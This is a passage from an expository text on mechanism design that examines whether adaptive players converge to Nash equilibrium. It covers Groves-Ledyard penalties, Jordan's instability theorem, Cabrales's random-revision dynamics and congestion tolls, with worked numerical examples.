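The proof also covers starting plans that are not simple fractions, as long as they are continuous, bids never fall as values rise, and nobody bids more than their value. Many types can make the same bid. As learning continues, the largest gap between any type's bid and its equilibrium bid always shrinks, though it may shrink much more slowly with more than two bidders.

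The proof assumes that the bidders start with the same plan and always update it in the same way, as copies of one program might. It is still an open question whether bidders who learn independently also converge. The result is therefore better evidence that a computer can find the equilibrium than that bidders using different software will reach it.

Gradient learning has a different outcome when each buyer's value is fixed. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026) studied this case with whole-number bids in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*. They proved that if the two buyers with the highest values use gradient learning, the average price is eventually at least the second-highest value minus 2. If the top two values are more than 2 apart, the average price approaches the second-highest value, and the buyer with the highest value wins almost every time.

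With fixed values of 80 and 60, the price therefore averages about 60 in the long run. The buyers end up close to the Nash outcome of the true state, although each needs to know only their own value and how the other is bidding. If both values were instead redrawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100 each round, a buyer with a value of 80 would bid 40 in equilibrium.

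## The argument that players reach equilibrium by adjusting

According to the adjustment argument, players with fixed preferences keep responding to one another's messages until they reach a Nash equilibrium. The argument is based on an idea older than game theory.

### From mineral springs to mechanisms

In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot considered two owners of mineral springs who sell the same water and have no costs. Each chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as the total rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total. An owner who expects the other to sell q earns most by selling (12 − q)/2. If the first owner sells 6, the second does best by selling 3. The first then replies with 4.5, the second with 3.75 and the first with 4.125. Both quantities approach 4, where neither owner wants to change.

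Economists argued about this story for decades (Streb 2015, *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*). Critics objected that the owners ignore information they have, because each treats the other's quantity as fixed even though it keeps changing. Owners who knew the whole situation could calculate that both would end up selling 4 and start there. Streb thinks the critics misread Cournot as describing people who know the model but solve it wrongly. Elsewhere in his book, Cournot discussed a monopolist who cannot observe the demand curve but can still find the price that brings in the most revenue.

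John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis interprets equilibrium in two ways. The first concerns what rational players who know the game would predict. In the second, the "mass action" interpretation, many people take each role in the game over time. They don't need to know the structure of the game, because they learn from experience which choices do well. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) point out in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that both interpretations are in the last pages of the thesis and that Nash published neither anywhere else.

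A mechanism usually has the same few players in every round instead of a large population in each role. Hurwicz applied adjustment to such players in 1972. As Maskin and Sjostrom describe it, each player keeps changing their message according to a fixed "response function" until the players reach a Nash equilibrium. Hurwicz introduced this process because he did not want to assume complete information.

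Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, writes that game theory rests on two "heroic assumptions": people maximize, and their expectations about one another are correct. The adjustment argument assumes a modest form of maximization and is meant to explain how those expectations could become correct.

### What adjustment requires

Write bᵢ(m₋ᵢ) for player i's best reply to the others' messages. In each round, every player replies to the round before:

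mᵢ(next round) = bᵢ(m₋ᵢ(this round)).

Suppose the messages approach some limit m*, and small changes in the others' messages cause only small changes in a player's best reply. Then the two sides of the equation approach m*ᵢ and bᵢ(m*₋ᵢ), so these must be equal. Each player's message in m* is therefore a best reply to the others', so m* is a Nash equilibrium.

Player i's reply depends on i's own preferences but not on anyone else's. Economists call a process with this property *uncoupled dynamics*. The limit of the process depends on everyone's preferences, although nobody has to report their own or guess anyone else's.

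Players need many rounds of adjustment to reach equilibrium. They have them when a town sets a parks budget every year, but not when it builds a single bridge. For a single decision, players could exchange provisional messages until nobody wanted to revise theirs, and the last ones would then be binding. But because the earlier messages aren't binding, players have less reason to make each one a best reply.

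Preferences must also stay fixed until the messages settle. If players draw new types each round, experience can at best lead them to a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, as in the first-price auction. Even stable tastes may not be enough, because a town that built a large park last year may want a smaller one this year.

Each player also has to observe enough about the others' messages to work out a best reply, and has to be short-sighted, choosing the best message on the expectation that the others will repeat their last ones. That expectation is wrong in every round until the messages settle. A player who noticed this might try to anticipate or steer the others' replies, but the argument assumes that nobody does.

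Even if all this holds, the messages may not converge. Convergence depends on the mechanism, and sometimes on a detail of it that doesn't affect the equilibrium outcome.

### The Groves-Ledyard mechanism

The mechanism that Groves and Ledyard published in 1977 is a good test, because it has a number that the designer can choose freely. Suppose five neighbours are deciding how large a park to maintain each year, at a cost of 5 per unit. Player i's benefit from y units is

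aᵢy − y²/2,

where a is 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 for the five players. Each knows only their own a. One more unit is worth aᵢ − y to player i, so it is worth 30 − 5y to the whole group. The park has the efficient size when this equals the cost of 5, which happens at y = 5.

If each neighbour paid for the units they chose to provide, the park would have only 3 units. The player with a = 8 would pay for all of them, and an extra unit would then be worth at most 4 to anyone else. Splitting the cost equally doesn't work either if each player can add to the total or subtract from it. The players would want totals of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so at least four of them would want to change any given total.

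Groves and Ledyard's solution adds a penalty for standing out. Each player sends a number mᵢ, which may be negative, and the size of the park is the sum of the five numbers. Player i pays

y + (g/2)[(4/5)(mᵢ − m̄₋ᵢ)² − s²₋ᵢ].

Here m̄₋ᵢ is the average of the other four messages, and s²₋ᵢ is their variance, the sum of their squared distances from m̄₋ᵢ divided by 3. The designer can choose any positive number for g. The first term is an equal share of the cost. The rest charges players for being far from the others' average and gives them a refund if the others differ among themselves. These charges and refunds add up to zero across players, so the taxes cover the cost exactly whatever the messages are. This matters in repeated play because the town has to pay for the park in every round, including those before the messages settle.

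*The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* explains where this odd formula came from. Groves and Ledyard started with a Clarke-Groves mechanism but let people report only quadratic benefit functions, which lets the budget balance. People whose benefits aren't quadratic cannot report them truthfully, but in a Nash equilibrium they report the quadratic function that gives their true value for one more unit at the efficient size. Some algebra then reduces each report to a single number.

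### Every penalty gives the right equilibrium

Raising mᵢ by a small amount raises y by the same amount. Player i gains aᵢ − y in benefit and pays 1 more towards the cost, while the penalty changes by g(4/5)(mᵢ − m̄₋ᵢ). The refund does not change, because it depends only on the other players' messages. Player i's best message therefore satisfies

aᵢ − y − 1 = g(4/5)(mᵢ − m̄₋ᵢ).

The average of the others' messages is (y − mᵢ)/4, so the right-hand side equals g(mᵢ − y/5). Adding up the five equations gives

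30 − 5y − 5 = g(y − y) = 0,

so y = 5. The penalty has dropped out. Whatever positive number the designer chooses for g, the mechanism has exactly one equilibrium, and it gives a park of the efficient size.

The value of g does affect what the players send. The equilibrium messages are

mᵢ = 1 + (aᵢ − 6)/g,

which gives −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 when g is 1, and 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2 when g is 10. It also affects how they share the cost. The player with a = 4 pays 6.67 in equilibrium when g is 1 and 5.17 when g is 10, for a park worth 7.5 to them.

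The mechanism doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. If the five values of a were 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the equilibrium size would still be 5. The first player would get a benefit of 2.5 and pay more than 5, so they would prefer no park.

### What happens round by round

Nobody in the group can calculate these equilibrium messages, because doing so takes the average of all five values of a. But everyone can reply to the last round. If the other four messages add up to S, player i's best reply is

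mᵢ = [aᵢ − 1 + (g/5 − 1)S] / (1 + 0.8g).

The player needs only their own a, the published value of g and the others' total. When g is 10, for example, the player with a = 6 sends (5 + S)/9. Adding up the replies of all five players gives the size of the park in the next round:

next y = [25 + 4(g/5 − 1)y] / (1 + 0.8g).

The table follows five groups that differ only in g. Each starts with everyone sending 0, so there is no park.

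| g | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | −10.8 | 33.1 | −44.9 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 0.7 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

When g is 1, the players see that there is no park, and each adds enough to bring the total closer to what they want. Each reply would be sensible if nobody else moved, but all five move at once and the park becomes far too big. They then all cut back by too much, which makes the size in round 2 negative, so an actual town would have to limit the messages. At the efficient size, the park is worth 62.5 more to the group than it costs, but at its round 1 size it is worth 135 less.

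The gap between the park's size and 5 changes by the same factor each round:

next y − 5 = [(0.8g − 4)/(0.8g + 1)] × (y − 5).

The gap shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1. The factor is always below 1, and it is above −1 when 0.8g − 4 > −0.8g − 1, or g > 15/8. Below that threshold, the overshooting gets worse each round. Just above it, such as at g = 2, the park's size swings back and forth for many rounds before settling. When g is very large, the size moves steadily but very slowly towards 5, because players care more about staying close to the others than about the park. At g = 100, the park has not reached half its efficient size after ten rounds.

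### Equilibrium analysis cannot choose the penalty

A designer who looked only at Nash equilibria would have no reason to prefer g = 10 to g = 1. With either value, the efficient size is the only equilibrium outcome and the budget balances. But short-sighted players reach that outcome when g = 10 and move ever further from it when g = 1. If the designer predicts Nash equilibrium because she expects players to adjust their way to it, her prediction is justified only for some values of g.

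Healy and Mathevet, in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, conclude that designers should add stability to their requirements for a mechanism. They were responding partly to laboratory tests in which players behaved more like people adjusting short-sightedly than like people who had calculated an equilibrium. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* defends Nash equilibrium against the Bayesian alternative on the grounds that stability makes Nash equilibrium a plausible long-run prediction even when preferences are private.

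In the park example, g = 5 looks ideal, because the players reach the right size in one round. The reason is that S disappears from the best reply, leaving

mᵢ = (aᵢ − 1)/5.

This message is a dominant strategy, so the players have nothing to learn. (Above 5, a higher total from the others makes a higher message better, so the messages are *strategic complements*. Below 5, it makes a lower message better.)

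This doesn't contradict the results showing that dominant strategies are often impossible. It works only because every player's value for an extra unit falls by exactly 1 with each unit provided, and the designer knows this. If it fell by 3 instead, the threshold for g would be three times as high, at about 5.6, and if the designer had chosen g = 5, the park's size would swing further from the efficient level each round.

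The designer therefore needs some information about preferences after all. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* proves that when people value money the same way whatever the outcome, adjustment converges if

g > nη,

where n is the number of players and η is a limit on how fast anyone's value for an extra unit can fall. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the park example, it requires g to be above 5, although anything above 15/8 would do. The designer doesn't need to know anyone's actual preferences, but without some limit on η no single value of g is safe. Equilibrium analysis required no such knowledge, because every positive g passed its test.

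### Large groups

The size of the group matters as well. If n players have benefits of the same form as in the park example and share the cost equally, a calculation like the one above shows that the park's size converges only if

g > n(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)).

This is 15/8 for five players, about 49.5 for 100, and about 499.5 for 1,000. With 100 players, a penalty of 10 would make the gap about eight times larger every round.

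Raising g to match creates another difficulty. Muench and Walker argued in *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) that players may be unable to reach the equilibrium when the economy is very large, even though it exists and is efficient. Healy and Mathevet explain two ways this can happen. If the penalty stays small as the group grows, adjustment becomes highly unstable. If the penalty grows too, payoffs become so flat that players have little reason to find their exact best message.

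Something like the second problem appears in the park example. Suppose a player's a is 2 above the group's average and everyone else is already sending their equilibrium message. If this player sends the average message instead of their own best one, they lose 0.18 with five players and g at 10, about 0.04 with 100 players and g at 50, and only about 0.004 with 1,000 players and g at 500. Many people would not bother to work out a better message for so little. But these small differences between messages are the mechanism's information about what people want. If everyone copied the average, the park would stay whatever size it already was.

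De Trenqualye reached a more favourable result in *Stability of the Groves and Ledyard mechanism* (1988), showing that the mechanism's equilibria can be made locally stable under general assumptions about preferences when players make Cournot best replies. Players who start close enough to a locally stable equilibrium return to it. This is compatible with Muench and Walker's argument, which concerns what happens to the mechanism as the group grows. But a group using new rules has no particular reason to start near an equilibrium. In *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics* (2011), Cabrales and Serrano contrast early work of this kind with their own, which concerns convergence from any starting point and is not about one particular mechanism.

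### Moving only part of the way

The instability at low penalties also depends on how far players move each round. Suppose that g is again 1, the penalty at which the first group went out of control, but each player goes only halfway from their last message to their best reply. Starting from nothing, the park's size is then 6.9, 4.2, 5.3 and 4.9 in the first four rounds, so the same penalty now works quite well.

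Page and Tassier (2008), in *On the Existence and Stability of Inefficient Boundary Equilibria*, study an even more gradual process. Players change their messages continuously, at a speed proportional to how much they would gain from a small change. In the park example, player i's message then changes at the rate

aᵢ − 1 − y − g(mᵢ − y/5),

and adding this up over the five players shows that the park's size changes at the rate 25 − 5y. It therefore approaches 5 whatever g is.

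Page and Tassier separate two forces in this process. The players' interest in the public good pushes the total towards the efficient level, but would allow individual messages to drift apart as long as their sum stayed the same. The penalty counters this by pulling the messages together, though on its own it would let them all drift up or down at once. Together, the two forces make the efficient equilibrium stable at every positive penalty.

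So a designer cannot call a mechanism stable without saying how its players adjust. Some penalties would lead cautious players to the equilibrium but not eager ones, and the designer may not know which kind will take part. A penalty well above the threshold allows for both but slows progress.

### When the equilibrium is not unique

The park example has only one equilibrium. Page and Tassier show that this is no longer guaranteed when the public good affects how much people value their private goods, as when a clean sea makes a beach house worth more. Theodore Bergstrom, Carl Simon and Charles Titus found in 1983 that the mechanism can then have many more equilibria, in which a majority of the players send the same high message and a minority send the same low one. With five identical players, there can be 15 of these, one for each possible minority of one or two players. They all give the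 efficient amount of the public good, but Page and Tassier prove that they are unstable, so players who adjust gradually will not stay at one after a small disturbance.

Those players may instead move further apart. A player in the minority sending low messages pays a larger penalty than the others and has less left to spend on private goods. Clean water matters less to someone with a smaller beach house, so this player wants less of the public good and lowers their message further. The majority receives the penalties as a subsidy, which makes them want more of the public good. If messages have no limits, the two groups can keep moving apart forever, much as players in an integer game keep naming higher numbers.

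If there is a lowest permitted message, the minority stops there. Page and Tassier call the result a boundary equilibrium. It gives an inefficient amount of the public good, but it is stable, and players who send the high message are better off than in the symmetric equilibrium. A few people who happen to start by sending messages that are too high may therefore have good reason to continue. Page and Tassier discovered these equilibria because simulated players in one of their models kept reaching them.

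A large penalty removes both kinds of asymmetric equilibrium, because players lose too much by differing from the others. A tight enough limit on the messages also removes them, because it keeps the two groups from moving far apart. Here too, whether adjustment leads to a good outcome depends on the choice of g, although the symmetric equilibrium is efficient at every g.

A large penalty has a drawback when players must choose their messages from a discrete set of numbers. Swarthout and Walker give an example in *Discrete implementation of the Groves-Ledyard mechanism* that has a unique, efficient equilibrium when messages can vary continuously. With discrete messages, it often has vastly more equilibria, many of them far from efficient.

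The same thing happens with the park if g is 20 and players may send only whole numbers. Suppose everyone sends 0, so there is no park. The player with a = 8 would gain 6.5 by sending 1, after paying their share of the cost, but would also pay a penalty of 8. Nobody else would gain as much, so everyone keeps sending 0. Everyone sending 2 is also an equilibrium, and the park is then twice the efficient size. If players could send fractions, the player with a = 8 could start with a small increase, for which the penalty is tiny, and the group would gradually reach 5.

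## Which rules make adjustment converge

In the park example, the designer can make adjustment converge by choosing a large enough penalty. For some goals, the designer has no such choice. Economists have found mechanisms whose Nash equilibria give *Walrasian* allocations, the ones people would reach by trading at prices that make demand equal supply for every good. But Jordan (1986), in *Instability in the implementation of Walrasian allocations*, proved that under certain conditions no way of adjusting makes those equilibria stable in every economy.

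### Jordan's instability theorem

Jordan's theorem covers well-behaved mechanisms that have only one Nash equilibrium whenever the economy has only one Walrasian equilibrium. Traders adjust their messages continuously, and the process is uncoupled, meaning that each trader responds only to their own characteristics and the messages currently being sent. Traders may otherwise move in any direction at any speed, even away from a best reply. Jordan shows that no such process makes the equilibrium locally stable for every economy in a certain class of economies with a unique Walrasian equilibrium. One player may be artificial, such as an auctioneer who raises the price of goods in short supply, so the theorem includes the older finding that an auctioneer's prices may never converge.

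A three-player game illustrates the difficulty more simply than a trading economy. The signed distances of the players' messages from equilibrium are x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each player is either *steady*, with a best reply that doesn't depend on the others' messages, or *reactive*, with a best reply of −2 times the sum of the others' distances. No player knows which kind the others are.

Suppose a smooth process makes the equilibrium stable whatever the players' preferences. A player who is already sending a best reply must stay put, because the others may be steady players who are also sending theirs, and a stable process has to rest at an equilibrium. Close to equilibrium, player i's message therefore changes at the rate

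kᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ),

where bᵢ is the best reply and kᵢ depends only on player i's own preferences. If the other two are steady, the process is stable only if kᵢ is positive (leaving aside borderline cases), so everyone has to move towards their best reply.

Now let all three players be reactive. If their messages are 1, −1 and 0, their best replies are 2, −2 and 0, so at equal speeds players 1 and 2 move further apart. Unequal speeds don't help. A process of this form can be stable only if

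k₁k₂(1 − 4) + k₁k₃(1 − 4) + k₂k₃(1 − 4) > 0,

where 4 is the product of two players' reactions, −2 and −2. The left-hand side is negative for all positive speeds. To avoid this, players would have to know how strongly the others react, which depends on the others' preferences.

Two people may want the same amount of a good at the equilibrium price but respond very differently when the price changes. According to Healy and Mathevet, Jordan remarked that the theorem relies on a wide range of such reactions. They also cite a 1987 extension to public goods, which covers *Lindahl* allocations, where each person pays their own price per unit and everyone wants the same amount at those prices. In the park example, the five prices are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to the cost of 5 per unit.

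Other rules of trade may do better. Mandel and Gintis's *Decentralized Pricing and the Equivalence between Nash and Walrasian Equilibrium* studies market games in which people choose private prices. It gives conditions under which the competitive equilibria are the only *strict* Nash equilibria, meaning those in which any player who changed only their own message would be worse off. These equilibria are locally stable under many kinds of evolutionary learning. The result doesn't rule out additional, non-strict equilibria, whereas Jordan's theorem requires the equilibrium to be unique.

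### Random replies in the canonical mechanism

Jordan's traders adjust smoothly, but Cabrales (1996), in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, studied players who revise at random in a variant of the canonical mechanism. Many people with the same preferences play each role, and one person at a time gets a chance to revise. That person may switch only to a message that does at least as well as their current one against the messages now in use. Every permitted switch has some chance of happening, including a switch to an equally good message.

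The variant treats disagreement differently from the earlier version. A lone dissenter succeeds only by being the designated "test agent", whose ranking shows that the others are wrong, and naming a designated outcome. Any other lone dissenter is punished. Wider disagreement leads to an integer game, whose winner gets their favourite outcome for the state they announced.

Cabrales makes three assumptions about the social choice rule:

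- N1 strengthens Maskin monotonicity. If an outcome is right in one state and wrong in another, some player strictly prefers it to an alternative in the first state and strictly prefers the alternative in the second.
- N2 requires that the designer can punish any player without hurting the others.
- N3 requires that nobody prefers another player's favourite outcome to the one the rule selects.

The three-member committee from earlier satisfies all three if the designer can impose fines paid to an outsider. Suppose S is the true state, so the right outcome is a, but everyone announces (b, T). With one person in each role, the members might proceed as follows.

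1. Member 1, the test agent, announces (a, S) and gets a.
2. Member 3, who wants b, announces (b, S) with the highest number. All three now disagree, so member 3 gets b.
3. Member 2, who wants a, announces (a, S). Member 3 is now the only dissenter, so the outcome is a and member 3 pays a fine.
4. Member 3 announces (a, S) to avoid the fine.

No player can now change the outcome without ending up worse off, so the players stay there. Other sequences are possible, and some go a long time without reaching a right outcome. But from any starting point, some path leads to a right outcome in a limited number of steps, and players follow it with probability at least ε > 0. The chance that they miss it n times in a row is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Players therefore reach a right outcome with probability one and never leave it.

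The integer game helps adjustment converge, despite Jackson's criticism of such devices. In every wide disagreement, somebody can gain by naming a higher number and can name the true state at the same time. Under N3, the remaining dissenters then have a reason to join an agreement on the truth, because otherwise the outcome is someone else's favourite.

The punishments in N2 matter just as much. In the original canonical mechanism, truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium, but it would not last. Once everyone announces (a, S), member 2 can switch to (a, T) and still get a. Since member 2 loses nothing by switching, this eventually happens. Member 3 can then change the outcome to b by announcing (b, S) with a suitable number.

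Cabrales also replaces the integer game with an outcome that everyone considers worse than anything the designer wants. Under somewhat different assumptions, players still reach a right outcome with probability one. The mechanism does not Nash implement the rule, because it has many bad equilibria. When several people disagree, there may be no one who can escape the bad outcome alone. But players in such an equilibrium lose nothing by changing their messages, so they drift until one more change would create agreement on the truth. A designer who trusts this kind of adjustment can therefore use mechanisms that are unacceptable under Maskin's theory.

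Cabrales assumes complete information, but each player's revisions depend only on that player's own preferences and the messages in use, so the dynamics are uncoupled. In principle, players could therefore converge without knowing the state. But they could then name the state only by luck, which could take a very long time in a club with trillions of possible states. The theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes, and Cabrales accepts that the result could be irrelevant if the process is slow enough.

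### How players drift away from the truth

Changes that don't hurt the player making them cause more trouble for mechanisms that rely on players avoiding dominated messages. Cabrales examines one that Abreu and Matsushima published in 1994. Players report their own preferences, a neighbour's preferences and then the whole state many times. Each repetition slightly influences the outcome, and small fines keep the repetitions consistent with the earlier reports. A false report about oneself is dominated because it can hurt the player if other reports are inconsistent, but it does no harm once everyone is telling the truth.

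A player may therefore change that report. The neighbour whose report no longer matches it faces a fine, so that player changes their report too. The players then have reason to switch their reports of the state, one repetition at a time, until the mechanism chooses the outcome for a false state. Nobody loses at any step. Cabrales proves that players can reach the right outcome this way, but can also leave it for the outcome the rule would select in any other state.

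A designer could let each player's report about themselves slightly affect the outcome even when everyone agrees. The 1992 mechanism of Abreu and Matsushima uses this idea and achieves the designer's goal with probability close to one. Telling the truth is then strictly better for the player, but only slightly, because a larger effect would produce the wrong outcome more often. If players ignore very small gains, the drift returns. Cabrales concludes that, to prevent this, players would have to care far more about the outcome than the designer does.

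Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, found that players may not converge to telling the truth even without such drift. They studied Sjöström's 1994 mechanism with an example in which three people divide one unit of a good. Players 1 and 2 want as much as possible. Player 3's ideal share is either ⅓ or ½. The other players know which it is, but the planner does not. The rule gives player 3 a share of ½ if the ideal is ⅓, and ⅓ if the ideal is ½, so player 3 would like to lie.

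All three players report player 3's ideal share. Players 1 and 2 risk getting nothing if their reports differ from player 3's. Player 3's report affects player 3's share only if the other two disagree, and telling the truth is then better for player 3. Suppose the ideal share is ½. Players 1 and 2 can then both report ⅓ in a Nash equilibrium, as long as player 3 tells the truth no more than 3/7 of the time.

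Cabrales and Ponti first assume that messages with higher payoffs spread faster. If players 1 and 2 quickly settle on the lie, player 3 gains less and less from telling the truth. That gain can disappear before enough people in player 3's role have become truthful, and the false equilibrium then survives. This equilibrium is fragile, because a small change can push player 3's honesty above 3/7 and lead everyone back to the truth. But it can be stable if newcomers occasionally replace existing players. In one version, it is stable when newcomers in player 3's role start out honest less than about 2% of the time and newcomers in the other roles start out honest half the time.

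If players instead always move towards a best reply, however little they gain, they reach the intended equilibrium from any starting point where every message is used at least a little. The mechanism's success therefore depends on how players respond to tiny differences in payoff, and the designer may know very little about that response.

### Which goals survive random adjustment

These examples suggest that if players eventually make every change that leaves them no worse off, play is sure to stay at an equilibrium only if it is strict. Cabrales and Serrano worked out which social choice rules a mechanism can implement under such adjustment. They count a rule as implemented if players can settle on every outcome it selects and on no others.

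A rule must first satisfy *quasimonotonicity*. Suppose it selects x in state θ, and for every player i and every alternative y,

uᵢ(x, θ) > uᵢ(y, θ) implies uᵢ(x, θ′) > uᵢ(y, θ′).

Suppose the rule selects x in state θ, and every outcome that is strictly worse than x for a player in θ is also strictly worse for that player in state θ′. Then the rule must also select x in θ′. This condition is Maskin monotonicity with strict inequalities. Players can settle on x in θ only if any change of message that alters the outcome leaves the player who makes it strictly worse off. Those alternatives are still strictly worse in θ′, so players can settle on x there too.

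The two conditions are the same if nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes, as in the committee. Otherwise, neither implies the other. One example has three players and a rule that rejects an outcome if some alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

| | Player 1 | Players 2 and 3 | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| State θ | x, then y, then w | y, then x, then w | x and y |
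| State θ′ | x and y equal, then w | y, then x, then w | y |

Maskin monotonicity would require the rule to keep x in θ′, because x has not fallen below any alternative in anyone's ranking. The rule drops x, so no mechanism can Nash implement it. But it satisfies quasimonotonicity, because player 1 strictly preferred x to y in θ and no longer does in θ′. If the true state is θ′ and everyone falsely announces x and θ, player 1 can obtain y by dissenting. Player 1 is indifferent between x and y in θ′, so the false agreement is a Nash equilibrium, but for the same reason player 1 eventually dissents and the agreement breaks up.

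A rule that rejects an outcome only if some alternative is strictly better for everybody satisfies Maskin monotonicity but can violate quasimonotonicity. Suppose players 2 and 3 prefer y to x, and player 1 is indifferent. The rule accepts both outcomes, but it must reject x if player 1 comes to prefer y. A mechanism that lets player 1 replace x with y when player 1 prefers y also allows this when player 1 is indifferent. In the indifferent case, adjusting players therefore never settle on x, even though the rule accepts it.

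The other condition, *no worst alternative*, requires that for every player and every selected outcome, some alternative is strictly worse for that player. The designer can then punish unnecessary dissent. Cabrales and Serrano prove that the two conditions are sufficient when there are at least three players. Quasimonotonicity is always necessary. No worst alternative is also necessary if players must settle on one combination of messages instead of moving among several that give the same outcome, at least when every player can sometimes affect the result.

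The same two conditions determine which rules a mechanism can implement in strict Nash equilibrium, again with at least three players who can each affect the outcome. The "no veto power" condition is not needed in this case. Because strict equilibria survive in many theories of learning and evolution, the result is less dependent on one model of adjustment.

A designer can achieve more goals if players only have to end up among the acceptable outcomes and may keep moving from one to another. The rule then needs to satisfy only a weaker form of quasimonotonicity. This weaker condition applies only when the strict comparisons still hold for every outcome that the rule selects in a state, which is often impossible when it selects many.

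### Private types bring back incentive compatibility

Cabrales and Serrano also consider players who know only their own types and have beliefs about the others'. Each type adjusts its message to do better on average across the others' possible types. Players don't learn about the state from outcomes, because they either forget each one or are replaced by new players with the same beliefs.

Any outcome on which players settle must then be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no type can gain on average by pretending to be another type. This is because a type that preferred what another type was getting could start sending that type's messages. A designer who relies on adjustment therefore still faces the usual limits on Bayesian mechanisms. In the earlier example with values of $0 or $80 and $20 or $100, traders who adjusted in this way could not settle on an arrangement that rewarded the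 seller for lying.

In a private-goods economy with at least three players, three conditions are together sufficient: a slightly stronger version of incentive compatibility, a Bayesian version of quasimonotonicity, and a guaranteed minimum of every good for everyone. But these results depend on players forgetting one another's messages, whereas the adjustment argument concerns players who remember those messages and respond to them.

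### Strategic complements are not always enough

Designers can also choose rules that make messages strategic complements, meaning that each player wants to raise their message when others raise theirs. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that if messages are also bounded, players who adapt in any of a wide range of ways end up between the lowest and highest Nash equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, they reach it.

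The park example has this property when g is at least 5, because a rise in another player's message then doesn't reduce player i's marginal gain from a higher message. A rise of 1 reduces that gain by 1 because the park is larger, but increases it by g/5 because the others' average is higher.

Healy and Mathevet warn that strategic complements do not guarantee convergence. Suppose two players choose numbers between −100 and 100, and each player's best reply is twice the other's number. If both start at 1, they go to 2, 4, 8 and so on until they reach 100. The equilibria are for both to choose −100, both 0 or both 100, so Milgrom and Roberts's result implies only that players end up somewhere between −100 and 100. Without limits on the messages, zero is the only equilibrium, and players who start anywhere else keep moving away from it. Healy and Mathevet construct a public-goods mechanism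 that has the same defect, although its equilibria give Lindahl allocations.

They recommend *contractive* mechanisms instead. In a contractive game, the best replies to two different lists of messages are closer together than the lists themselves, by at least a fixed proportion. The game then has only one equilibrium, and players reach it whether they reply to the last round or to an average of recent rounds, provided they eventually stop responding to old rounds.

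In the park example, when g is 10, each player changes their message by 1/9 of any change in the others' total. If the four others are all within a distance d of equilibrium, the player's reply is within 4d/9 of it. The mechanism is contractive whenever g is above 15/8, so requiring g to be at least 5 would needlessly exclude values between 15/8 and 5.

In 2010, Mathevet designed mechanisms with strategic complements for players with private types and tried to keep the range of equilibria small. Yan Chen's 2002 mechanisms have strategic complements and give Lindahl allocations. Healy and Mathevet report that Matt Van Essen later showed that Chen's mechanisms are contractive under the same restrictions, which removes the doubt about their stability. However, their budgets don't balance before players reach equilibrium.

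### Stable rules for Lindahl and Walrasian allocations

Lindahl allocations guarantee that nobody is worse off than without the public good, while the Groves-Ledyard mechanism does not. But Healy and Mathevet prove that a contractive mechanism cannot achieve Lindahl allocations for a wide range of preferences if each player sends only one number. Every list of numbers would be an equilibrium for some preferences, so any penalty like the one in the Groves-Ledyard mechanism would distort an outcome that should be a Lindahl allocation. Without such penalties, the designer cannot control how strongly players react.

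One mechanism asks each player for two numbers, a requested amount of the public good and a guess based on the next player's request. It provides the average request and penalises wrong guesses. It also uses the guess about a player to set that player's price, so people who want more pay more without directly controlling what they pay. The penalties disappear in equilibrium, but until then they keep players from overreacting.

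With suitable settings, the five neighbours in the park example would request 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 units. The park would have the efficient size of 5, and the neighbours would pay the Lindahl prices of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 per unit. The neighbour with a = 4 would receive 5, whereas under the Groves-Ledyard mechanism with g at 10 the same neighbour would pay 5.17. The largest gap between a message and its equilibrium value shrinks by at least a fifth each round. With five or more players, additional payments can balance the budget in every round.

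Healy and Mathevet also give a contractive mechanism for Walrasian allocations. They avoid Jordan's result by restricting preferences. People must value money the same way whatever the outcome, and the designer must know both an upper and a lower limit on how fast the value of another unit falls. Without the lower limit, demand could be arbitrarily sensitive to price. Someone whose price rises by 1 wants one unit less if the value falls by 1 with each unit, but 100 units less if it falls by only 0.01. Healy and Mathevet prove that no mechanism for these goals can be contractive if this rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

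### Prices that make every improvement a shared one

William Sandholm took another approach in work published from 2002 onwards, including a pricing scheme for congested roads. Payments can sometimes give a game a *potential function*, a single quantity that rises whenever any player makes a change that improves their own payoff. If players change one at a time and there are finitely many combinations of choices, these changes must eventually stop, because the quantity cannot rise forever.

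Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and road B always takes 10. Without a toll, at least nine drivers use road A, and the total travel time is 91 or 100 minutes. The smallest possible total is 75, with five drivers on each road.

An extra driver delays everyone already on road A by one minute. If a minute is worth the same to everyone, the authority can charge each driver on road A for the delay they cause, which is n − 1 minutes when there are n drivers. Someone who joins n drivers then bears a cost of

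(n + 1) + n = 2n + 1,

instead of 10 on road B. Joining also changes the total travel time by exactly 2n + 1 − 10. Each driver who switches to lower their own cost therefore lowers the total by the same amount, and they stop at five on each road. If some drivers dislike one of the roads for private reasons, the authority doesn't need to know. Those drivers take their own dislike into account, and it counts equally in the total cost.

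Drivers still need to revise their choices gradually or one at a time. If road A is empty and everyone switches to it at once, each spends 10 minutes and pays a toll of 9, so they all want to switch back. According to Cabrales and Serrano, a 2005 paper by Sandholm gives a concavity condition under which simple price schemes are globally stable. Healy and Mathevet point out that payments usually cannot create a potential function when people choose among continuous amounts of public and private goods and their preferences vary widely.

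### What the designer has to know

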